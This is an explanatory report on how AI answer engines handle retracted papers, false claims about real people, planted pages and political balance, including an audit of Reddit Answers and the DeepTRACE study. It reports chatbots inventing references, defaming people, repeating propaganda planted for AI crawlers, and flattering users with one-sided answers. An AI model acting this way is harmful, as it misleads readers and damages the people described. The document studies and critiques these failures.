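Search should help, since the notice is usually online. Labenbacher, Niederer and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of AI Tools in Citing Retracted Literature*, tested nine free tools between June and September 2025 on 15 retracted papers, ten of them the most cited and five the most recently withdrawn. For each paper they asked for an overview of its topic, for relevant articles, for a summary of the paper, whether it had been retracted, and why. A tool passed only if it handled all five questions correctly:

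| Tool | Papers handled correctly throughout (of 15) | Papers that appeared in topic overviews without a warning (of 15) |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT 5 | 8 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 | 7 | 6 |
| ChatGPT 4 | 6 | 3 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 6 | 3 |
| Perplexity | 5 | 6 |
| Copilot | 4 | 2 |
| SciSpace | 0 | 8 |
| ScienceOS | 0 | 6 |
| Consensus | 0 | 6 |

The bottom three products are made for researchers. Labenbacher and colleagues suggest that several of them search their own static databases, which may not keep up with services that record retractions. If so, the databases are missing corrections that journals have already made.

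The scoring was strict, so an answer that called a paper "heavily criticized" without mentioning its retraction counted as wrong. With only 15 papers, a difference of one or two between tools means little. Results were also inconsistent when questions were asked twice, with Consensus's score changing on a quarter of them.

In *How should academic retrieval augmented generation (RAG) systems handle retracted works?*, the librarian Tay describes turning the title of one well-known retracted paper into a question for AI research tools. Elicit, AI2 Scholar QA and the deep research modes of OpenAI, Gemini and Perplexity flagged the retraction. SciSpace and the scite assistant summarised the paper without mentioning the retraction.

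A tool can also legitimately cite a retracted paper if it tells the reader about the retraction. In *AI misuse of retracted literature*, Yao, Gu and colleagues (2025) gave three chatbots the conclusions of 93 retracted stem-cell papers and asked which study had reached each one. ChatGPT-4o based 74 answers on retracted papers and disclosed the retraction in about 60 percent of them. Grok 3 based 69 answers on retracted papers and disclosed the retraction in 32. DeepSeek-V3 used only one of the retracted papers, but it invented a reference in 82 of its 93 answers.

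Chatbots are no better at screening a reference list. Retraction Watch's *AI unreliable in identifying retracted research papers, says study* describes a test in which 21 chatbots tried to identify the retracted papers among 132 publications. Their answers were unreliable and changed when the researchers repeated the prompts.

The newest commercial model in these tests is ChatGPT 5, from mid-2025, so current systems may do better. The tests on memory are likely to stay relevant longer than the others, because any model without search will miss a retraction that came after its training.

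### What a person described falsely can do

The quickest way to challenge a claim is to tell the company, for example with the feedback button that engines commonly show beside an answer. These reports are private, and there is no public record of what the company did with them, not even a frozen queue like Grokipedia's. Outsiders therefore cannot measure how often a report changes an answer.

James Keene, an author and former FBI operative, alleges in a defamation suit that Google's AI Overviews continued to make false claims about him after he complained. He says that in May 2025 they described him as serving a life sentence for the murders of three women. According to Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026), one Overview attributed the life sentence to Wikipedia, although the suit says the Wikipedia article did not mention one. Keene complained twice that month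 and again after another false answer in June. The suit says that Google privately apologised for an "unknown error" by its AI. It also quotes an Overview from June 2026 that again had Keene serving a life sentence, and later ones that called him a gun dealer and a drug "kingpin".

Google had not answered these allegations when Bot Mutiny reported on the case in October. If they are accurate, a bad source page doesn't easily explain the repeated error. Google may have fixed one answer without fixing the cause, so that the error returned when someone reworded the question or Google updated the model.

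**Data protection complaints.** The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, requires companies to keep personal data accurate and gives people a right to have errors corrected. The Austrian privacy group noyb has filed two complaints against OpenAI over this right. The first, in April 2024, concerned a wrong date of birth that ChatGPT gave for the group's founder, Max Schrems. According to the complaint, as reported by Fortune (2024), OpenAI told Schrems it could not stop the model from generating the wrong date and did not disclose where the date came from. According to heise online's *ChatGPT turns man into murderer*, OpenAI's position was that it could only block certain prompts. noyb replies in *ChatGPT provides false information about people, and OpenAI can't correct it* that a company can keep records of its training data and so have some idea of its sources.

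The second, more serious complaint concerns Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian man. When he asked ChatGPT about himself, it produced a false story that he had murdered two of his children, mixed with real details of his life. In March 2025 noyb asked Norway's regulator to order OpenAI to delete the output and fine-tune the model.

ChatGPT had already stopped telling the story by then, which noyb attributes to the chatbot's new ability to search the web for information about people. Holmen and noyb still worry that the false information remains inside the model, the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre reports. Their complaint therefore concerns the model's weights. If ChatGPT answered without searching, it could in principle tell the story, or one like it, again.

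The law may not cover such cases. In *When AI hallucinates facts about individuals*, a legal analysis from October 2026, Jansen argues that an invented statement counts as personal data only if it appears factual rather than fictional. The story about Holmen included his full name and a prison sentence, so it seems to meet that test, but no regulator has decided the question in his case. The case moved to Ireland, and noyb still listed it as pending some 20 months after filing.

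In a US defamation suit, a public figure must show that the publisher knew a statement was false or recklessly disregarded the truth. A complaint to the company is therefore evidence that it knew, even if the complaint doesn't change the answer. Keene, whom the court treats as a limited public figure, bases much of his case on those early complaints.

The case of Wolf River Electric, a solar contractor in Minnesota, is simpler. According to PPC Land, a marketing news site, its staff noticed cancelled contracts in late 2024, and former customers said they had read on Google that the state attorney general had sued the company. There was no such lawsuit. Wolf River's complaint against Google states that Google cited numerous sources, none of which contained the claim. One customer cancelled a contract worth $150,000, and the company put its losses for 2024 at $24.7 million. The Volokh Conspiracy's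 *Google Missed Key Deadline in Suit Alleging Google's AI Libeled Business* (2026) describes the suit as considerably stronger than earlier ones, because Wolf River is apparently not a public figure and has evidence of lost business.

Wolf River's case also shows that correcting sources cannot fix every wrong answer. According to Wolf River, the cited pages were already accurate, so their publishers had nothing to fix. A reader who checked the links would have found the error, but the customers who cancelled evidently did not check them.

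Courts have so far given the companies' warnings less weight than the companies hoped. In Keene's case, Google argued that its Overviews are starting points for research, not statements of fact, and cited its notice that AI "may include mistakes". The judge let part of the suit proceed in September, partly because the parties dispute whether the notice appeared. In Delaware, a judge allowed the activist Robby Starbuck to sue over accusations from Bard, Gemini's predecessor. Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026) reports the judge's view that ordinary defamation law governs the early stages, though the dispute opens "a new frontier".

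A German court has issued a preliminary injunction barring Google from repeating claims made in an AI Overview. Two Munich publishers had found that searching for their names with the word "scam", which Google's autocomplete suggested, produced an Overview linking them to fraud. UTS (2026), a commentary from the University of Technology Sydney, describes the summary as erroneous. Google did not correct the claims after a cease-and-desist letter, according to ASIS, an association of security professionals. Search engines usually have some protection because they only direct users to other people's pages, but the court held Google directly responsible for what the Overview claimed. PPC Land reports that the ruling was the first of its kind in Germany.

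| Case | Statement at issue | Latest reported step |
|---|---|---|
| noyb for Schrems, against OpenAI | Wrong date of birth | With the Irish regulator's complaints unit since January 2025, still pending late that year |
| noyb for Holmen, against OpenAI | Murder of his children | With the Irish regulator, pending in November 2026 |
| Wolf River Electric v. Google | Lawsuit by the attorney general | Back in Minnesota state court since January 2026 |
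| Two Munich publishers v. Google | Links to scams | Preliminary injunction, 28 May 2026 |
| Starbuck v. Google | Sexual assault and other crimes | Motion to dismiss failed, 24 July 2026 |
| Keene v. Google | Life sentence for murder | Amended complaint, 14 October 2026 |

*Google to challenge German ruling* (Foo, 2026) reported in June that Google had announced it would appeal the Munich ruling. The timeline in noyb's *C078 OpenAI OpCo, LLC* shows how slowly regulators handle complaints. The Austrian regulator took four months to decide that the complaint was not its alone to handle, and the Irish regulator took four more to pass it to the right unit. An injunction works faster, but it covers only the claims it names.

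### Planted pages

A BBC journalist changed ChatGPT's answers by publishing a false claim to be a champion hot-dog eater, which the chatbot then repeated to other users. Landymore (2026), in *AI Chatbots Won't Stop Recommending Scam Websites to People Trying to Shop*, cites the stunt as evidence that fooling chatbots is not difficult.

The trick probably worked because almost nothing else on the web covered the journalist's eating record. An engine searching for such a topic finds one page that answers the question and none that contradicts it. A planted page about the height of Mount Everest would compete with thousands of others.

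Sellers of fake goods can exploit the same gap. Landymore reports a study in which the company Podqi asked three chatbots where to buy products from about 151 brands. Risky sites, such as ones impersonating real shops, appeared in 15 percent of Perplexity's answers, 8 percent of ChatGPT's and 4 percent of Gemini's. Of the answers that showed a risky site, 57 percent recommended it, 34 percent listed it without comment and 9 percent warned against it. Smaller brands fared worst, perhaps because they have fewer genuine pages to compete with the fakes.

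Governments and their supporters also plant pages. The Pravda network, about 150 Moscow-based sites, publishes pro-Kremlin falsehoods for AI systems to pick up. The Decoder reports that six of ten chatbots repeated the network's invented story about the speaker of Moldova's parliament. Microsoft's Copilot stopped citing the sites in March 2025, but then cited the network's posts on the Russian social platform VK. Blocking a site fails here, as blocking a crawler did for *USA Today*, because the same text is available at another address.

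NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, found in 2025 that chatbots were spreading false information at twice the rate of a year earlier. Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) reports that the rate rose because chatbots had begun to search the web and declined fewer questions. Both changes made chatbots more accurate on some prompts and more prone to falsehoods on others.

A later test by NPR and NewsGuard had more encouraging results. They asked chatbots and search engines about false narratives from China, Iran and Russia (Huo, 2026, *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda*). The chatbots mostly debunked the narratives and were less likely than search engines to repeat them uncritically. The AI summaries above search results did worse. The two tests differ too much for a comparison to measure progress, but the second shows that a system can have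 access to new pages without repeating their false claims.

Developers could make it harder to plant false claims by having an engine wait until several independent sites support a new claim. But corrections often start on a single site too, as when a journal retracts a paper or a fact-checker identifies a fake image, so the engine would repeat those errors for longer. The trade-off is most severe for little-known people and small companies. They may be able to change an answer faster by publishing an accurate page about themselves than by going to a regulator or a court, but a hostile stranger can publish a false page just as quickly.

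## Reddit Answers: what one summary keeps of a discussion

On a discussion site, many people may give conflicting answers to the same question, so an engine has no single page to credit. Reddit Answers, a search feature launched in December 2024, condenses such discussions into one text. It quotes some comments, links each quotation to the original, and lists the threads it used. According to heise online's *Reddit answers with AI*, Reddit says the AI adds no views of its own and tries to reflect what people have written.

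In *The Wisdom of the Loudest*, Goyal, Wang and Chandrasekharan (2026) could test that description unusually closely because they could compare the comments an answer used with the ones it left out. Every answer draws only on Reddit, which lets researchers download whole threads.

### How the audit separates the stages

The team chose 20 communities where people ask for advice on subjects such as money, health, law, work and family. Ten were large, with a median of 3.5 million subscribers, and ten were small, with a median of 210,000. A language model turned real posts from the past year into short questions, 500 per community, because Reddit Answers refused about three-quarters of the full posts. The team submitted all 10,000 questions three times, about five hours apart, and downloaded every thread listed in the 30,000 answers, a total of 337,690 threads containing 14.68 million comments.

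A comment can be missing from an answer because the engine never retrieved its thread, or because it retrieved the thread but picked other comments. A comment the engine picks can still lose its character when the model rewrites it. The audit measures retrieval by the threads and communities each answer lists, selection by comparing chosen and unchosen comments in the same thread, and rewriting by comparing the answer's language with that of the comments it quotes. These failures need different repairs, since a better writing model cannot restore a comment it never received.

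### Retrieval and the difference between runs

| | Questions from large communities | Questions from small communities |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs of runs that listed identical threads | 41.8% | 24.6% |
| Questions with identical threads in all three runs | 27.2% | 11.6% |
| Median overlap between the threads of two runs | 0.60 | 0.43 |
| Threads from the community where the question arose | 17.7% | 15.7% |
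| Answers that listed the post behind the question | 35.7% | 42.6% |

The overlap is the number of threads that two runs share, divided by the number that appear in either. Two lists of ten threads that share six have an overlap of 6/14, or 0.43.

Nearly all the variation between runs came from retrieval. When two runs for large communities listed identical threads, the answers were almost word for word the same in 89.6 percent of cases. When the threads differed, the answers matched that closely in one of 8,657 pairs. The same pattern would appear if Reddit sometimes returned a stored answer, though Goyal and colleagues state that the system answers each submission afresh.

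Answers to the same question usually resembled each other, even when they drew on different threads. They scored 0.91 for similarity of meaning, where 1 is identical, compared with 0.33 for answers to different questions from the same community. A person who asks twice may therefore get much the same advice, based on different people's comments. The score is also a poor way to detect lost dissent. *Faithful Summarisation under Disagreement via Belief-Level Aggregation* (2026) cites earlier work in which summaries suppressed minority views and still scored as semantically similar.

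Other engines vary at least as much. Sielinski found that the websites cited in different runs overlapped by about 0.30 for Gemini, 0.40 for SearchGPT and 0.50 for Perplexity. *Don't Measure Once* (2026) compared runs of the same prompt no more than a day apart on four engines and found average overlaps of 0.32 to 0.43. The studies counted sources differently, so their figures can't be used to rank the engines. For Gemini, Grossman and colleagues found a correlation of 0.55 between changes in the sources and changes in the text, a weaker link than in Reddit Answers.

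The answer itself can also vary between runs. In *Ask Again* (2026), two runs of the same request for a list put a different item first 32 percent of the time. *Characterizing Web Search in The Age of Generative AI* (2025) found that repeated runs of GPT-Search and Gemini gave different answers to 15 to 22 percent of questions that allow only a yes, a no or a mixed answer.

A typical Reddit answer combined threads from about seven communities. For questions from small communities, larger ones supplied roughly two-thirds of the threads. When a thread's original post had a score 2.7 times as high, the odds that the engine found it were 24 percent higher for large communities and 16 percent higher for small ones.

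Goyal and colleagues do not treat leaving the home community as a fault. Their figures probably overstate how often it would happen in real use, because the model that wrote the questions removed details such as nationality unless they were central. Five of the ten small communities serve a single country, among them r/PersonalFinanceNZ and r/UKJobs, and a real user from New Zealand might well have mentioned the country in the question.

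The audit also reports that for 79.3 percent of a sample of questions, no retrieved thread matched the question as closely as the original post did. This is weak evidence of bad retrieval because each question was a rewording of its original post. Better evidence is that threads from the home community matched slightly more closely than threads from elsewhere, so a closer match does not explain why the engine retrieved threads from other communities.

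### Selection favours comments that were already prominent

To study selection, the team compared comments only within the same thread, which rules out differences in topic or popularity between threads. The results are odds ratios. The odds of selection are the chance that the engine picks a comment divided by the chance that it does not, and a ratio of 2 means the odds double. The third column below shows how each ratio changes the chance of selection for a comment that would otherwise have a 5 percent chance. For graded features such as score, the ratio is for an increase of one standard deviation, a typical difference between comments.

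| Feature of the comment | Odds ratio | A 5% chance becomes | Odds ratio, top-level comments only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher score within the thread | 2.88 | 13.2% | 2.86 |
| Contains an external link | 2.25 | 10.6% | 1.59 |
| Top-level (answers the post, not another comment) | 1.97 | 9.4% | – |
| Longer | 1.79 | 8.6% | 1.77 |
| More formal | 1.49 | 7.3% | 1.33 |
| More directive ("should", "must") | 1.07 | 5.3% | 1.06 |
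| More experiential ("I", past tense, feelings) | 0.79 | 4.0% | 0.87 |
| Posted later | 0.73 | 3.7% | 0.72 |

Prominence matters far more than style in which comments Reddit Answers chooses. The median chosen comment scored higher than 91 percent of the comments in its thread, compared with 45 percent for the comments left out. Chosen comments appeared a median of 1.2 hours after the post, compared with 5.9 hours for those left out. Of the chosen comments, 92 percent were top-level, compared with 53 percent of all comments.

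Reddit Answers modestly favors formal, directive prose over accounts of experience. Reddit's voters also gave higher scores to formal comments and lower scores to experiential ones. Score, position and timing account for about half of the preference for formality and 37 percent of the penalty on experience. The rest comes from Reddit Answers' own selection.

Formal comments might answer the question better, which the audit could not measure directly. When the comparison was limited to top-level comments, which all reply to the original post, the main results held but the style effects weakened. A second check estimated that a hidden factor would have to be about six times as influential as score, position and timing to explain away the penalty on experience. The apparent effects of hedges and words of certainty failed both checks, and the team drew no conclusions from them.

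### Rewriting turns testimony into advice

The word "I" in "I disputed the charge and got my money back" provides a little provenance by showing that the claim rests on one person's case. Rewriting removes nearly all of that provenance. For example, "Disputing the charge can get your money back" could rest on one case or a thousand.

On 1,000 of the questions, words such as "I" and "my" made up 3.3 percent of the comments that Reddit Answers quoted and 0.06 percent of its own text. Past-tense words made up 2.7 and 0.9 percent, respectively. The counts for its own text presumably exclude the quotations, which would have made the first-person share much higher, so readers still see some first-person accounts in the answer.

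Much of this happens whenever a model writes an answer. When the researchers had GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5 search the web to answer the same questions, first-person words made up about 0.3 and 0.9 percent of their answers. Reddit Answers was more formal than its sources, while GPT-5 was less formal. Reddit Answers also used slightly more hedges than the comments it quoted (4.7 percent of words, compared with 4.0) and fewer words expressing certainty.

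Some of the rewritten claims also lack support. The team split answers into individual claims and had two automatic judges check 2,000 of them against the quoted comments, the other listed comments, and the eight most similar comments that the answer had not used. One judge found no support in any of these comments for 28.8 percent of the claims, the other found none for 11.0 percent, and both rejected the same 8.7 percent. The judges disagreed too much to establish a rate, but both found the most unsupported claims in answers about finance.

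### One question from thread to answer

One of the audit's questions, from r/PersonalFinanceNZ, was "How long are you fixing your mortgage rate right now?" It asks what other people are doing, so their accounts are the answer. The thread and the answer below are invented to match the audit's results.

Within an hour, someone writes, "You should split the loan between one-year and two-year terms, since rates are likely to fall." The comment gets 140 points. Six hours later, another person writes, "I fixed for five years and slept well while my friends' payments jumped," and it gets 12 points. Under the first comment, a third person replies, "People said rates would fall last year too. I believed them, and it cost me $400 a month." Voters push that reply down to −3.

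The engine may never retrieve this thread. It found the original post for fewer than half of the questions from small communities, and if the question doesn't name the country, it may turn to larger forums where mortgages work differently. If it does retrieve the thread, the first comment is the most likely to appear in the summary because it is early, top-level, popular and directive. The second comment has a small chance of appearing, and the reply has almost none.

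The answer might then read, "Many borrowers split their loan between shorter terms because rates are likely to fall. Others prefer the certainty of a longer term." It links to the first comment. "Many borrowers" may refer to one person whose comment has 140 points. The reader can see that people choose different terms, but not that anyone disputes the forecast or that a borrower lost money by trusting a similar one.

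### Whether losing unpopular comments means losing disagreement

Goyal and colleagues conclude that selection makes minority and contrarian positions less visible, but they measured votes and did not classify comments by what they advised. Comments with a score of zero or less made up 5.1 percent of all comments but only 0.53 percent of those selected. Comments that Reddit had flagged as controversial had 26 percent lower odds of selection than others in the same thread, or 42 percent lower among top-level comments.

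A low-scoring comment may express a minority view, but it may also be a joke, an insult or bad advice. Popular comments can also disagree with each other, so an engine that picks only popular comments can still pass on opposing recommendations. The preference for top-level comments is more concerning, because people on Reddit usually dispute a comment by replying to it. An engine that skips replies can keep several competing recommendations but lose the objections to each. Someone could test this directly with the audit's data by labelling the position each comment takes and comparing the range of positions in the thread with the range in the answer.

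Studies that did measure viewpoints support part of the inference. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) tested how well 18 language models summarised opinions that 3,000 Americans had written on ten public questions. The models consistently under-represented minority positions, even though the test scored each summary only against opinions the model had received. If the same holds for Reddit Answers, deliberately retrieving varied views, as Goyal and colleagues recommend, would not be enough. The study scored the summaries with a judge model trained on people's ratings. Its scores correlated with people's at only about 0.48, though this was well above the correlation for the general-purpose models it replaced.

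Liu and Zhang (2026) examined the selection and summarising of posts separately on Weibo, a Chinese social network, and found that both shifted the result towards positive emotion. Reddit Answers used more negative-emotion words than its sources, so the direction of the shift depends on the system.

Mentioning both sides does not guarantee a fair picture either. In an experiment with 144 people, Govers, Sew and colleagues (2026, *Narratives and Perspectives*) found that narrative summaries made polarised threads seem more balanced than they were. The invented mortgage answer has the same weakness, since a reader can learn little from "many" and "others" about how many people took each side.

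### What a thread hides and what a link restores

Sorted threads also hide comments, so they are not the full record that the comparison so far has assumed. In *Rating Effects on Social News Posts and Comments*, Glenski and Weninger (2016) noted that Reddit showed only the top 200 comments by default, while popular posts often drew thousands. In 2013 and 2014 they cast random votes on new comments, and a single early downvote cut the final score by 37.4 percent on average. Part of what Reddit Answers treats as popularity is therefore luck. *The Ranking Effect* (2025), an experiment with 585 people, found that position also affects which posts get attention in Reddit's feed of popular posts, though participants seldom gave it as a reason for their choices.

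Some opinions never enter the thread. Zhao, Yang and Bernstein (2025), in *Mapping the Spiral of Silence*, surveyed members of 12 political communities on Reddit and found that people who believed they held a minority view stayed silent 72.1 percent of the time. They were also less likely to upvote posts expressing such views. This gives some reason to think that low scores indicate dissent, at least in politics, though advice forums may differ.

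Reddit's comment sorting already filters what people see in a thread, and Reddit Answers adds a narrower filter. In the thread, readers can change the sort order and keep scrolling, but in the answer they see the few comments it quotes.

Its links are a strength, however. Nearly every answer linked at least one quotation to a named comment, and only about 0.2 percent of answers listed sources without quoting any. Readers who follow a link can see the comment's score, the replies that dispute it and the community it came from. Those with an account can usually reply to the author, which makes the link more like one to a Wikipedia talk page than an ordinary web citation.

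Reddit Answers also draws on users' experience, which some engines rarely cite. Across all the tests of GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5, only 18 of 4,932 citations led to Reddit, and most of the rest led to sites such as those of tax offices and hospitals. Oumi's audit found that Google's AI Overviews cite Reddit much more often.

These strengths depend on people opening the thread. *AI summaries in social media improve dialogue but reduce engagement* (Heseltine, Bail and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments on simulated social media in which summaries improved the quality of users' comments but reduced engagement with the conversations. Access to threads may also narrow. In *Reddit Is Going Login Only. Blame Google*, Vargas (2026) reported in October that Reddit would start testing a login-only mode, partly to keep AI companies from copying its content. Under such a rule, a person without an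 account could not follow a link to a quoted comment and see who had disagreed.

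## Debated questions: whether the answer gives both sides

A summary of a Reddit thread can omit the replies that dispute a comment, and an answer about a public controversy can omit the opposing case. A one-sided answer, which gives only arguments for or only arguments against, makes claims harder to contest even if all its links work, because the reader doesn't learn that anyone disagrees. In *DeepTRACE*, Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues (2025) measured how often answer engines give one-sided answers and checked the citations in the same answers.

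### Two tables and eight measures

The researchers, most of them at Salesforce, started from an earlier study in which experts tried out answer engines and identified 16 kinds of failure. They turned the failures that software could detect into eight measures, then used scripts to put 303 questions to nine public search engines and research agents. The results date from August 2025. ProCon, a website that sets out the arguments on contentious issues, was the source of 168 questions, and experts supplied the other 135. The debate questions are worded to favor one side, as in "Why can alternative energy effectively not replace fossil fuels?"

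A language model, GPT-5 by default, split each answer into statements and separated those that addressed the question from filler. For debate questions, it sorted the statements by whether they agreed with the question's slant, disagreed with it, or were neutral. It also rated how confident the answer's language was, from 1 to 5. Software downloaded the listed sources, and the model judged which of them supported each statement.

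The result is two tables, each with a row for every statement and a column for every source. The citation matrix shows which sources a statement cites, and the factual support matrix shows which sources support it. Suppose someone asks, "Why should the Ostrel Dam be removed?" about the invented dam, and the engine lists three sources. Laid on top of each other, the two tables might look like this:

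| Statement | Dam company's report | Hydrologists' article | Angling club's website |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. There are several points to consider. | – | – | – |
| 2. The dam cuts flood damage by only about 15 percent. | cited | supports | – |
| 3. It keeps salmon out of the upper river. | – | cited, supports | supports |
| 4. Repairing it would cost more than removing it. | – | cited | – |
| 5. Its reservoir is filling with silt. | cited, supports | supports | – |

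| Measure | Definition | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| One-sided answer | The answer lacks pro statements or lacks con statements | Yes |
| Overconfident answer | The answer is one-sided and its language scores 5 out of 5 for confidence | Yes, if it scores 5 |
| Relevant statements | Relevant statements ÷ all statements | 4/5 = 80% |
| Uncited sources | Listed sources that no statement cites ÷ listed sources | 1/3 = 33% |
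| Unsupported statements | Relevant statements that no listed source supports ÷ relevant statements | 1/4 = 25% |
| Source necessity | Fewest sources that together back every supported statement ÷ listed sources | 1/3 = 33% |
| Citation accuracy | Citations whose source supports the statement ÷ all citations | 2/4 = 50% |
| Citation thoroughness | Citations whose source supports the statement ÷ all cases of support | 2/5 = 40% |

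The second statement shows why the researchers needed both tables. A listed source supports the 15 percent figure, but the statement links to the company's report, which gives 40 percent. Citation accuracy is close to citation precision in earlier audits.

Two details in the paper are wrong or unclear. Its formula for uncited sources divides the number of *cited* sources by the total, though its example counts the uncited ones. To measure source necessity, the paper uses the Hopcroft–Karp algorithm, which pairs statements with sources one to one. In the dam example, the algorithm would form three pairs and count all three sources as necessary, although the hydrologists' article alone backs every supported statement.

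### Results by system

| System | Statements per answer | One-sided | Overconfident | Relevant | Unsupported | Citation accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 deep research | 142 | 54.7% | 15.2% | 87.5% | 12.5% | 79.1% |
| YouChat deep research | 53 | 63.1% | 19.6% | 45.5% | 74.6% | 72.3% |
| Perplexity deep research | 30 | 63.1% | 5.6% | 22.5% | 97.5% | 58.0% |
| GPT-5 web search | 35 | 69.7% | 16.4% | 41.1% | 58.9% | 31.4% |
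| Gemini deep research | 24 | 80.1% | 11.2% | 12.4% | 53.6% | 50.3% |
| Copilot Think Deeper | 37 | 94.8% | 0.0% | 13.2% | 90.2% | 62.1% |

All six systems exceeded the 40 percent one-sidedness rate that Narayanan Venkit and colleagues call problematic, but stayed below 20 percent for overconfidence, which the researchers consider acceptable. The ordinary search modes of Bing Chat, You.com and Perplexity gave one-sided answers to between about 50 and 83 percent of debate questions. Perplexity had the highest rate and used very confident language more than 90 percent of the time, while the other two toned down their language on debate questions.

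The paper's summary gives citation accuracy as 40 to 80 percent. The lower end comes from Gemini, which scores 40.3 percent in the text but 50.3 percent in the table. GPT-5 with ordinary web search scores 31.4 percent, below that range.

### How far to trust the figures

Two people rated the confidence of 100 answers, and the model's ratings correlated with theirs at 0.72. On 100 checks of whether a source supported a statement, the correlation was 0.62. Correlation measures whether the model and people rank items similarly, but it doesn't show whether they use the scale the same way. A model that rated every answer one point too high would still correlate perfectly with people, but it would label many more answers overconfident because only answers rated 5 count as overconfident.

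For yes-or-no judgements, a judge that erred 19 percent of the time in each direction would produce a correlation of 0.62 if half the statements in the check were truly supported. Under Lee and colleagues' formula, such errors pull every score towards the middle. GPT-5 deep research's true citation accuracy would be about 97 percent rather than 79, and GPT-5 web search's about 20 percent rather than 31. The researchers do not report which error was more common, so nobody can make this correction properly. But the gap between the best and worst systems is probably real, and may be wider than the table shows.

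Neither check covers the sorting of statements into pro and con. The one-sidedness figures depend on that sorting, and the paper reports no comparison of it with people's judgments. The rule also favours long answers, because a single opposing statement is enough to pass. If every statement had a 1 percent chance of taking the other side, an answer with 142 statements would pass 76 percent of the time, and one with 24 would pass only 21 percent of the time. GPT-5 deep research wrote by far the longest answers and had the lowest rate of one-sided answers.

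An answer with only neutral statements also counts as one-sided. Copilot's 94.8 percent rate of one-sided answers may therefore include some that avoided the debate instead of taking a side, since the judge found only 13 percent of its statements relevant and never rated its one-sided answers as strongly confident.

The figures on support are hard to reconcile. Perplexity's research reports had about six citations each, and 58 percent of these were accurate, or three to four per report. Yet the unsupported rate of 97.5 percent implies that only about one report in six contained a relevant statement with any support. Both can be true only if nearly all the accurate citations were on sentences the judge had classed as filler, but the judge was told that sentences with citations are almost never filler. The team also reports making about 80,000 support checks, while comparing every statement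 with every source in the six systems' answers would take about two million. It may have checked only some pairs, or the number may come from a smaller, earlier version of the audit. The very high unsupported rates are therefore weaker evidence than their precision suggests.

### Whether a one-sided answer is a fault

Narayanan Venkit and colleagues asked GPT-5 deep research why we should ban bottled water, and it wrote a report in favour of a ban. When they asked why we should not, it wrote one against, covering the environment, the economy and public health. They call this sycophancy, meaning that the system sides with the user, and warn that it can create echo chambers. But each question asked for one side's reasons, so a one-sided report was a direct answer to it.

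The AI companies' definitions are closer to the second view. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) treats "asymmetric coverage" as bias only if several legitimate viewpoints exist and the user has not asked for a single-sided explanation, so neither bottled-water report would be biased. The main measure in Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) is whether responses to opposite requests have equal depth and strength of evidence, so the two reports together could even count as a success.

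Both approaches judge a system across users, but each user sees only one answer. A person who asks why bottled water should be banned may never have seen the case against a ban, and an equally good report making that case does not help if only someone else receives it. For contestability, the content of each answer matters more than the system's performance across users.

Neutral questions are a cleaner test of whether an answer engine gives both sides, because they don't suggest that the user wanted a one-sided reply. Grossman and colleagues asked neutral questions, such as whether LGBT rights should be protected by law, and found that a third of Google's AI Overviews opened with a yes or a no.

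### The companies' own tests

Anthropic sent 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 topics to six models. Each pair made the same kind of request from opposing political positions, for example for a persuasive essay or an evaluation of evidence. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded the responses for even-handedness, and separately for whether each acknowledged opposing perspectives:

| Model | Even-handed | Acknowledged opposing perspectives |
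|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% | below 31% |
| Grok 4 | 96% | 34% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% | 46% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% | 35% |
| GPT-5 | 89% | below 31% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 66% | 31% |

Four models scored at least 94 percent for even-handedness, but each acknowledged the other side in fewer than half of its responses. Many of the prompts asked for essays or jokes, where few people expect a counterargument, so these low rates aren't necessarily a failing. Still, a high even-handedness score is little evidence that a given reader will see both sides.

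Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 agreed on 92 percent of even-handedness grades, while human graders in a similar exercise agreed on 85 percent. Agreement between the models does not make their grades correct. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, they sometimes disagreed because GPT-5 passed a pair of responses even though one sounded helpful and neutral but did not engage with the request. The gap between the two graders was largest for Llama 4. Anthropic tested mainly US politics and single replies, and published the method so that others could rerun it. *Clash of Languages* (2026) applied Anthropic's grading rules to prompts in several languages and found that the same models' neutrality shifted with the language.

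OpenAI wrote about 500 prompts on 100 topics, with five versions for each topic, ranging from emotionally charged liberal to emotionally charged conservative. GPT-5 graded the responses for bias from 0 to 1 on five criteria, including asymmetric coverage. GPT-5's own responses scored about 30 percent lower than those of earlier models, the worst of which scored 0.138. OpenAI also estimates that fewer than 0.01 percent of ChatGPT's real responses show signs of political bias, but that is a share of all responses, including those unrelated to politics. The test left out web search because separate systems find and select the sources, so it does not cover ChatGPT as an answer engine.

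Both companies published these tests under political pressure. Fortune (2025) reported that Anthropic released its test as the Trump administration intensified its campaign against "woke AI". In October 2026, Anthropic announced scores of 99 percent for Claude Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5. The Stochastic Parrot's *Anthropic's 99% Even-Handedness Score and a 36-Pair Mirror-Prompt Test Beside It* (2026), an article on a machine-run site, reports that the site could not find the number of pairs, the grader or the margin of error behind that score. The site ran its own 36 pairs through Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, and a judge from another company passed 34 to 36 of them. Even a score of 36 out of 36 is compatible with a true pass rate of 90 percent.

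### Tests by outsiders in 2026

In June, *The Washington Post* asked models more than two dozen political questions that researchers at Dartmouth College and Stanford had designed to resemble what people ask chatbots. Schaul (2026), in *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?*, reported that Gemini gave both left- and right-leaning positions in more than 90 percent of its answers, while the model behind ChatGPT gave an exclusively right-leaning position only once. According to AInauten's summary of the test, which has the same title, GPT-5.5 gave only left-leaning arguments in 80 percent of its answers. The Decoder reported that Claude Opus 4.8 gave both sides in 57 percent of answers and only the left-leaning side in the other 43 percent. Grok 4.3 gave more right-leaning answers than any other model, but it gave exclusively left-leaning answers even more often.

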